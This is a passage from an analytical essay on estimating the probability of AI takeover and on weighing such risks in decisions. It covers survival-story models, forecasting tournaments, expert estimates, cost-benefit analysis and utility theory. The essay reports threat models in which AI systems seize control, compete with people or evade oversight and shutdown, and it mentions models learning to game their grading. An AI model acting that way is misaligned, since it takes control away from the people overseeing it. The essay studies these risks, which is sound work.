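They treat these as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes would all have to line up. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the chances that each layer works when the earlier ones have failed, then

$$P(\text{doom})=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4).$$

They apply the formula to several imaginary people.

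| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine about each layer. For someone who gives every layer between 5% and 25%, the formula yields a range from 32% to 81%. (The paper puts the lower end at 24%, which would be right for five layers.)

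Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the probability of doom is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep doom below 5%, this person must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75%. The philosophers doubt that anyone is entitled to so much confidence, because powerful systems may compete with people for resources. Oversight also relies on fallible people and shutdown switches, and it would have to work almost perfectly for the few thousand years that the estimate covers.

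The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, because catastrophe requires every survival story to fail, just as it requires all of his steps to happen. But the lists differ in length and in what they leave out, and this alone can change the answer. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might give every question an even chance. They would get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six steps and 6.25% from the four survival stories. A fifth survival story would halve the second figure to 3.1%. If they instead listed four independent routes to catastrophe, any of which would be enough, they would get 94%. Giving each step an even chance therefore doesn't express any particular view about takeover, because the list determines the result.

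Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, points out that a chain of steps gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because it misses catastrophes that happen in some other way, while a list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because it misses other ways to survive. His example of an omission is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some hostile to human goals, in which each prevents the others from taking control. Adding a catch-all entry for "any other way to survive" does not solve the problem of unforeseen states, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

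Dung recommends using both methods and treating a clash between them as a sign of error. For example, a person who accepts Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% by 2070 can't comfortably also be the moderate optimist in the table, whose upper bound over thousands of years is 6.25%. (The two works define catastrophe a little differently, so this is only a rough test.)

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and they are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. An unlisted reason, they say, is possible but would be surprising. This analogy seems to favor their method too much, because people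 know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has watched a civilization deal with AI more capable than itself.

The layers may also fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone with no reason to favour any answer, the structural relations between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first appears. To see one way this can happen, suppose all four layers have the same unknown failure rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that all four fail is the average of the rate's fourth power, which is 20%, rather than the 6.25% obtained by raising the average rate of one half to the fourth power. Grossi adds that two kinds of uncertainty from the first section, about what an act leads to and about which states belong on the list, affect any such estimate.

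Very low estimates are also sensitive to the possibility of a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the strong optimist puts the probability of doom at one in ten thousand, but allows a 5% chance that the argument for that figure is flawed, and would put doom at 10% if it were. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, which is about 0.5%, or roughly fifty times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. The same correction would hardly change the estimate of someone who starts at 10%.

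### Asking forecasters and researchers

The largest organized comparison of opinions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made and debated forecasts in four stages, and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had excellent records on questions that resolve within a few months or years.

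*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median forecasts from domain experts and superforecasters. The experts put human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, which AI experts put at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. Four months of debate, with money at stake, barely narrowed the gap. If the disagreement had come mainly from facts that only one side knew, the debate should have done more to reduce it.

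The wording of the question also affects the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for odds of the form "1 in X", with familiar rare events for comparison, their median estimate of extinction risk was many thousands of times lower than when it asked for a percentage. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found a smaller effect of the same kind. One group gave a median of 5% to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

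Cappelen and colleagues point out that this survey fits their own estimates. That is only mild support, since many of the researchers may never have studied the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would have reasons to seek power. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them. Carlsmith similarly says that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already take it seriously.

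The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports the probabilities both groups had given to the scores that language models later achieved on three standard tests.

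| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each result 2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 17 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that overstates the evidence, because all three results had the same underlying cause, the rapid improvement of language models. The results are still a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about the pace of AI progress.

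This is much weaker evidence about takeover. In Carlsmith's breakdown, the pace of progress bears most directly on whether powerful systems will exist. Raising that step from 65% to certainty, without changing the others, moves his total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. For the moderate optimist, ruling out a technical plateau doubles the probability of doom to 12.5%. Fast progress may also raise the later steps because, as Carlsmith notes, it leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them. But a forecaster who is right about test scores can still be wrong about whether AI systems will seek power or whether people will manage to stop them, and none of the three tests measured either.

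### Estimates from late 2026

Some of the highest recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He opened his November lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, as humans are now, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk at about 10% for the coming year (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% for the next three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

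Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, somebody will within a year have a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government. Christiano thinks humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling such a system, even if its developer had trained it entirely inside a data center. Better ways of grading AI behaviour should help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes the underlying worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano as calling the last three to six months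 "extremely alarming" to people who follow the field closely.

These figures are reasonably consistent. If a takeover next year would require a superintelligence of this kind, a one in three chance of the system and a 10% chance of takeover imply a 30% chance of takeover once the system exists. A total of 50% over three years implies a 44% chance of takeover in the last two years if there is none in the first. That is a steep rise, but one would expect it from someone who thinks the necessary systems are probably more than a year away.

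The 50% figure is conditional on what AI companies do, so it isn't directly comparable with the tournament's forecasts, which allow for whatever precautions people end up taking. The conditional figure is more useful for decisions. Deciding whether to pause AI research, for example, requires estimates of the probability of takeover with and without a pause. An overall probability averages the two, weighted by a guess about which choice people will make. Cappelen and colleagues note in passing that the chance of doom given a particular safety strategy may matter more for choosing a strategy than the overall chance.

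Estimates also differ in what they count. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom, but not political control by AI alone. Christiano's takeover could leave people alive and free in their personal lives, so it would not always count as doom. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction was "not unreasonable", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that on another occasion he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and added that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". The two figures need not conflict, because catastrophic harm covers more than extinction.

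The superforecasters' 0.38% is still the obvious low estimate to compare with Christiano's. They made it just before the release of ChatGPT and were later surprised by AI progress, so they would have reason to raise it now. It is less clear by how much, since most of their disagreement with the experts may be about the later steps. People who think the risk is small also have less reason to publish a number, and some of the best-known sceptics object to giving one at all.

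### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is induction from the frequency of similar events, which insurers use for car accidents, but no past events are similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is deduction from a well-tested theory, which astronomers use to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no theory describes how AI and society will develop together. The third is subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think produces only guesses that look more rigorous than they are because they are expressed as numbers.

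People make good subjective forecasts of elections and wars, but nobody can check whether the same skill carries over to rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 6%. Humanity's survival would favor the first forecaster by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.94, which is almost no evidence, and after extinction nobody would be left to compare them. A forecaster could exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still keep an excellent record on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

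This part of the argument is strong, and the tournament supports it. But it counts equally against confident claims that the risk is small. A government that adopts only policies worth having even if the risk were negligible is favoring the low estimates. If the probability is unknown, policies should also make sense in the case where it is high.

Some critics defend giving numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning without replacing it. Tracking accuracy works for forecasts of test scores, but it helps with takeover only if people also forecast intermediate events, such as the first AI system to do a trillion dollars of damage. Breaking the takeover question into steps also makes it possible to track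 accuracy. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly argues for tracing how particular hazards could lead to harm and estimating the likelihood of each scenario, while accepting that deep uncertainty about AI models will probably remain. Carlsmith gives numbers mainly because readers would learn even less from the phrase "significant risk" about where they disagree with him.

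Another reply is that the decision can't be postponed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials when they warned of disaster before its 1986 launch. Rough and disputed probabilities are all anyone has in such cases, and doing nothing is one of the options. Carlsmith similarly says that our actions often express "bets" about the future even if we never make a forecast.

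However, deciding whether to take a precaution only requires knowing whether the probability is above or below a threshold. In the earlier example, the precaution reduces utility by 5 units and prevents a loss of 100, so someone who maximizes expected utility should take it only if the probability of takeover is above 5%. A government that declines it because the probability is unknowable is acting as if the probability were below 5%, though it doesn't need to know whether the figure is 0.4% or 4%, since the choice would be the same. How much the unreliability of the estimates matters therefore depends on the threshold. Carlsmith, Christiano and the superforecasters would all recommend a precaution worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. At a threshold of 5%, they would disagree, and the forecasting record is not yet precise enough to settle who is right.

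Analysts can also ask experts for something other than a single probability, as *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends to policymakers. A range would at least show which thresholds an expert is unsure about.

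## Weighing the probability against the stakes

The larger the loss from a catastrophe, the lower the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. Suppose that spending \$1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive today, so the money saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of \$125,000 each. If it lowers the risk by only one in a billion, it saves 8 lives in expectation, at \$125 million each.

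The US Department of Transportation valued saving a life at \$11.8 million in 2021, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* At that value, the billion dollars is well spent if it lowers the risk by more than about one in 94 million. A donor might instead compare the spending with bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about \$5,000 by an estimate that Thorstad (2023) cites in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. To match the nets, the money would have to lower the risk by one in 40,000. The decision to spend it can depend on whether it lowers the risk by one in a million or one in a billion, and nobody can measure the effect of safety spending accurately enough to tell which.

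### Counting future generations

How much the spending lowers the risk matters much less if future people count too. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives. In the example above, the billion dollars would save a life for ten cents if it lowered the risk by one in a million, and for \$100 if it lowered the risk by one in a billion, both far less than it costs to save a life with bed nets.

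Bostrom also considers a future in which most minds run on computers, which he estimates could hold at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom gives 10²⁰, apparently a slip.) The difference doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number far exceeds the good a donor could do in any other way. He proposes that people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

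The calculation depends on assumptions about value. Bostrom supposes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life happens or whether the person already exists. Many people reject the last assumption because they see no great loss in a happy person never being born. It is also unclear how much of the future's value an AI takeover would destroy. Bostrom counts all intelligent life that originates on Earth as "humanity", so machines that replaced us could in principle preserve much of what he values, though he warns that a successor to our species might not.

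### What present lives alone can justify

Shulman and Thornley think this argument proves too much, because it could also justify cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. Voters would not accept that, so Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend more on preventing catastrophes.

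"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" evaluates a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than \$400 billion. The programme is assumed to lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying would fall by at least 5/9 of that, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At \$7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is \$1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves \$646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits to them alone would exceed the programme's cost.

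The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number here. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves a fairly narrow margin, though their best guess is 0.5 points. The AI measures are easier to justify because they cost at most \$10 billion and would pay for themselves by lowering the risk by about one in 65,000.

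The economist Charles Jones asks how much a society should spend on AI risk in particular. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. He starts from a risk of 1%, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If people spend a share $s$ of GDP every year, the risk that remains is

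$$\delta(s)=0.5\%+0.5\%\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10s}.$$

Jones values a life at \$10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending on reducing the risk is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This share is so high because avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5%.

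Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but in 33% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If we spread the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI evenly over the rest of the century, it comes to about 0.05% a decade. At that level, with his other starting values unchanged, the best share in Jones's model is zero.

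That result partly reflects Jones's formula, in which even the first dollars reduce risk very little. Under it, spending 1% of US GDP for ten years would cost about \$2.8 trillion and lower a 1% risk by only 0.03 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect \$400 billion to lower risk by 0.1 points. A few cheap and effective measures could be worth funding at a level of risk too low to justify a vast programme. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed, so his model cannot compare safety spending with slowing development.

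### Surviving more than one century

Bostrom's billion-year future requires humanity to survive every later danger as well as this one. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each century of human life has the same value $v$ and carries the same risk of extinction $r$. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r)+v(1-r)^2+v(1-r)^3+\dots=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

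If the risk is 20% a century, which is close to several published estimates for this century, the future is worth only four centuries like ours. If the risk is 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999 such centuries.

Surviving the present century is worth $v/r$, the value of the century itself plus that of the future after it. An action that removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by $fr$, so it is worth $fr \times v/r = fv$. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of human life. When the risk is higher, removing the same fraction of it raises the chance of survival by more, but survival is worth less, and in this model the two effects cancel.

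In his 2023 paper, Thorstad uses this to challenge Bostrom's description of a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point as "small". For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting the full ten million centuries, the risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century, and no single generation can keep it that low for all later centuries.

The usual reply is that we are living through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk is high now but will become very low if we get through the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for the first two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Surviving this century is then worth 801 centuries like ours, compared with five if the risk stayed at 20%. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value falls back to about five, because humanity would probably not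 reach the safe period.

The table gives the cost per life saved by the billion dollars under each of these assumptions. The second and third rows assume 8 billion people in every century, each living for a hundred years.

| What the future holds | Risk falls by one in a million | Risk falls by one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | \$125,000 | \$125 million |
| 20% risk in every century | \$25,000 | \$25 million |
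| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | \$156 | \$156,000 |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives | \$0.10 | \$100 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He argues that if new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology may make the future worse. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser lack detail. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety, but the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology.

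Thorstad sets aside the most important argument here, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. If people built superintelligent systems and kept control of them, those systems might help to manage every later risk. Humanity might then have to survive the danger of takeover only once. This is a conjecture, but it can affect the calculation even if it is improbable. Someone who gives the two-century time of perils a 10% chance, and a constant 20% risk per century the other 90%, should value surviving this century at 0.1 × 801 + 0.9 × 5, or about 85 centuries. His objection therefore greatly reduces the value of survival only for people who are nearly certain that the danger will never pass. The weakness of this reply is that a hypothesis with a 10% chance accounts for 95% of the value, and an even more optimistic hypothesis with a much smaller chance could outweigh both.

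### Accepting long odds

Many people are reluctant to give up a sure benefit for a small chance of a much larger one. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith defends taking such gambles, using the example of a choice between saving one life for certain and having a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If every life counts equally, the gamble has ten times the expected value, although it has a 99% chance of saving no one. Carlsmith gives three arguments for taking it.

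The first argument reaches a small probability through a series of coin tosses. Suppose you are indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. Applying this seven times makes you indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so you would prefer it to saving one person for certain.

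For the second, suppose the 1,000 people live if you draw ball number 1 from an urn of 100 balls. It makes no difference to each person which ball saves them, since all the balls are equally likely to be drawn. If you reassign people so that each ball saves ten of them, the gamble becomes a certainty of saving ten.

Finally, suppose the 1,000 people are all drowning and the safe option would save one of them at random. That option gives each person a 0.1% chance of living, while the gamble gives each a 1% chance, so every one of them would want you to gamble.

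These arguments show that a low chance of success is not in itself a reason to refuse, but they are less convincing when applied to the far future. A one-in-a-billion effect on extinction risk is a guess, unlike the known odds of drawing a ball from an urn, and Carlsmith accepts that hesitation in real cases may reflect how much an estimate could change with more information. The drowning people also exist whatever you choose, whereas most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people will exist only if humanity survives, so nobody can appeal to what they would all prefer in the same way. Carlsmith also recognizes that the coin-toss argument has no natural stopping point. If some prize is always good enough to justify another toss, a person should give up any benefit, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something greater.

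### Recklessness, timidity and an upper limit on utility

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that this problem is hard to avoid. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them, your chance of living past that day is less than one in 10²¹.

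Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends every trade. Under such a theory, you should always give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a big enough prize. Under a timid theory, you should stop trading at some point, where no larger prize, however enormous, would make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. The only alternative is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which violates Savage's requirement that preferences form a consistent order.

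Expected utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one, because then a prize already close to the limit cannot get much better. Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded. Savage reported this in a new footnote to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, saying that he and the mathematician Peter Fishburn had discovered it, to his surprise. Until then, the book had left the question open and advised caution with unbounded utilities.

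*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes the result to two features of Savage's theory. The world divides into infinitely many events that each have a nonzero probability, and any assignment of consequences to those events counts as an act. If utility had no upper limit, some act would give a utility of at least 2 with probability 1/2, at least 4 with probability 1/4, at least 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each of these consequences adds at least 1 to the act's expected utility, so the act is better than any single consequence. By the sure-thing principle, improving one of the consequences makes the act better still. But Savage's last axiom implies that two acts are equally good if both are at least as good as every consequence. To avoid this contradiction, Savage's axioms require utility to have an upper limit.

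The axioms do not determine where the limit lies. If it is far above the value of 10⁵² lives, Bostrom's calculations still hold, but a lower limit can change them greatly. Suppose that the utility of $n$ future lives is $K(1-e^{-n/K})$, with $K$ equal to 100 billion. Small numbers of lives then count almost in full, but futures of 10¹⁶ and 10⁵² lives both count as about 100 billion. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth at most 100 lives, so if that reduction costs a billion dollars, each life costs at least \$10 million instead of \$100.

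A limit on utility also rules out treating a takeover as infinitely bad. If it were infinitely bad, no benefit could justify any increase in its risk. Savage rejected the same idea about a person's own death because people will accept the small risk of crossing a street just to greet a friend.

Timidity also has drawbacks. If the total value of the world has a limit, the value of saving more people depends on how much good there is already. Beckstead and Thomas point out that events in remote parts of space and time, which nobody can affect, could then change which act is best. A government deciding whether to risk a takeover might need to know how many happy beings live in other galaxies. That seems absurd, but it is easier to accept than recklessness, under which any sufficiently grand story about the future could determine every decision.

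### When the future has no expected value

Some gambles over unbounded values have no expected value at all. In the Pasadena game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss $n$, you win $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and lose $2^n/n$ when $n$ is even. The probability of each result is $1/2^n$, so the expected value should be

$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\dots$$

But adding these terms in a different order can produce any total, and nothing in the game makes one order the right one.

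Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the real future may have the same defect. In his model, civilization spreads into many clusters, which the expansion of the universe carries too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster can die out or found new ones, and the more clusters there are, the less likely it is that all of them die out. Life in them could be good or miserable on average. Enormous good and bad futures are then likely enough that the good ones contribute an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so the sum is undefined. If the model has any probability above zero, the expected value of every present choice is also undefined, and expected value theory cannot rank even two breakfast cereals as equally good.

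Wilkinson's repair starts by lining up the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best. Cut off the same small share of probability, $\varepsilon$, at each end, calculate the expected value of the rest, and see what number it approaches as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. If $v(P)$ is the value of the outcome a fraction $P$ of the way along the line, the option is worth

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\int_{\varepsilon}^{1-\varepsilon}v(P)\,dP.$$

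A gamble that is symmetric around zero is then worth zero, as one would expect. To compare two options whose values are still undefined, he applies the same procedure to the difference between their outcomes at each point along the line. This ranks saving a child's life above doing nothing, and an ordinary gamble keeps its usual expected value.

The repair makes comparisons possible again, but Wilkinson acknowledges that it violates the independence principle, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better. The repaired theory is also still reckless. It implies that if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, the slightest increase in the chance of reaching it outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today.

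Another way to avoid the problem is to use bounded utilities, which level off for very good and very bad outcomes, so that expected utility is always finite. Wilkinson would rather avoid this solution, because it means giving up the idea that a million extra lives matter equally however many there already are. But that idea conflicts with Savage's axioms, so somebody who relies on those axioms to justify maximizing expected utility has little reason to insist on it. The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley don't raise the issue, because they involve only billions of lives and changes in risk that are small but not minuscule.

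### An example with three policies

An invented example shows how probabilities and stakes combine when the utilities are bounded. A government can let AI developers proceed at full speed, require them to work in stages with safety tests between stages, or halt development of more powerful systems. It does not know whether alignment is easy or hard. If alignment is easy, ordinary methods will keep powerful AI systems from seizing control. If it is hard, proceeding at full speed will end in a takeover. The utilities run from 0 for a takeover to 100 for a safe and rapid transition.

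| Policy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Staged development | 85 | 40 |
| Halt | 50 | 60 |

Staged development delays the benefits of AI but gives developers some chance of noticing problems in time. A halt gives up most of the benefits. A halt scores slightly higher if alignment is hard, assuming countries would then disagree less about keeping it in place.

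Let $p$ be the probability that alignment is hard. The expected utilities are $100-100p$ for proceeding, $85-45p$ for staged development and $50+10p$ for a halt. Proceeding is best if $p$ is below 0.27, staged development is best between 0.27 and 0.64, and a halt is best above 0.64. At $p=0.5$, for example, the three policies score 50, 62.5 and 55. The probability of a takeover is a separate quantity that depends on both $p$ and the policy.

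The ranking depends on the utilities chosen. If staged development had a utility of only 20 when alignment is hard, because the tests missed most of the dangerous systems, it would be best only when $p$ was between about 43% and 47%. If a takeover had a utility of −1,000 instead of 0 and the other entries stayed the same, proceeding would be best only when $p$ was below 1.4%. Two people who agree on the probability that alignment is hard can therefore still disagree about what to do.

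## Deciding when the evidence fits many probabilities

A government using the three-policy example would have to assign a value to $p$, the probability that alignment is hard. The evidence may not single out one value. Much of what decision theorists know about how people respond to such ambiguity comes from experiments with coloured balls and cards.

### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or white in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a person can bet on its colour for a prize.

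| Bet | Red | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | win | lose | lose |
| K | lose | win | lose |
| L | lose | win | win |
| M | win | lose | win |

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, discussed problems like this one, in which he thought many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms nor want to. Most people prefer J to K and L to M. They seem to consider red more likely than black in the first choice and less likely in the second, so no probability for black fits both. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, which requires anyone who prefers J to K to prefer M to L. J and K have the same outcome on white, as do L and M, and without the white column J is the same bet as M and K is the same as L.

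Ellsberg's explanation is that people prefer odds they know. J wins with probability 1/3, but K's probability of winning could be anything from 0 to 2/3. L wins with probability 2/3, but M's could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Ellsberg tried his problems on several leading decision theorists, and some of them violated the axioms and stood by their choices after thinking them over. Savage was one of these, although he had corrected himself when Allais pointed out a similar violation.

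Later experiments mostly confirmed the pattern, but its strength depends on the setting. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, measured it by varying the proportion of red. For each subject, they looked for the probability of red at which J and K seemed equally good, and the probability at which L and M did. Savage's theory requires the two probabilities to be the same, and both will be 1/3 for someone who follows the theory and thinks black and white equally likely. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will accept a smaller chance of red to get J, so her first probability will be below 1/3 and her second above it.

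The experimenters tried to make their subjects' world as small as possible. They used cards instead of balls, counted out the deck in front of the subjects, shuffled it by machine and had a subject turn over the card that decided the bet. These precautions matter because a subject who suspects a rigged deck thinks she has an opponent who wants her to lose, and preparing for the worst against such an opponent is rational even by Savage's standards.

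Binmore and colleagues were surprised to find that assuming people treat black and white as equally likely predicted the choices much better than the alternatives did, and that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. One possible explanation is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's point that a person can remove the ambiguity herself. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or white, she wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Subjects could do something similar by betting on black in one round and white in another. When the experimenters removed the simplest way of doing this, the results did not change significantly.

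Binmore cites two other studies that found little ambiguity aversion, but he doesn't count them as a triumph for expected utility theory. The theory seems to predict well only after researchers screen out some subjects, such as those who change their answer when a question is reworded.

So some of the aversion to unknown odds is probably suspicion of whoever is offering the bet. That doesn't help with AI takeover, where nobody can check the odds beforehand. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely works for black and white cards because nothing distinguishes the two colours. It is less useful for takeover, where the resulting probability depends on how many steps or survival stories someone lists.

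### Sets of probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example with neither known odds nor symmetry. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next thing will be toothpaste? An answer of 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%, and more computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Elga quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that someone can refuse to give a number because of "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary.

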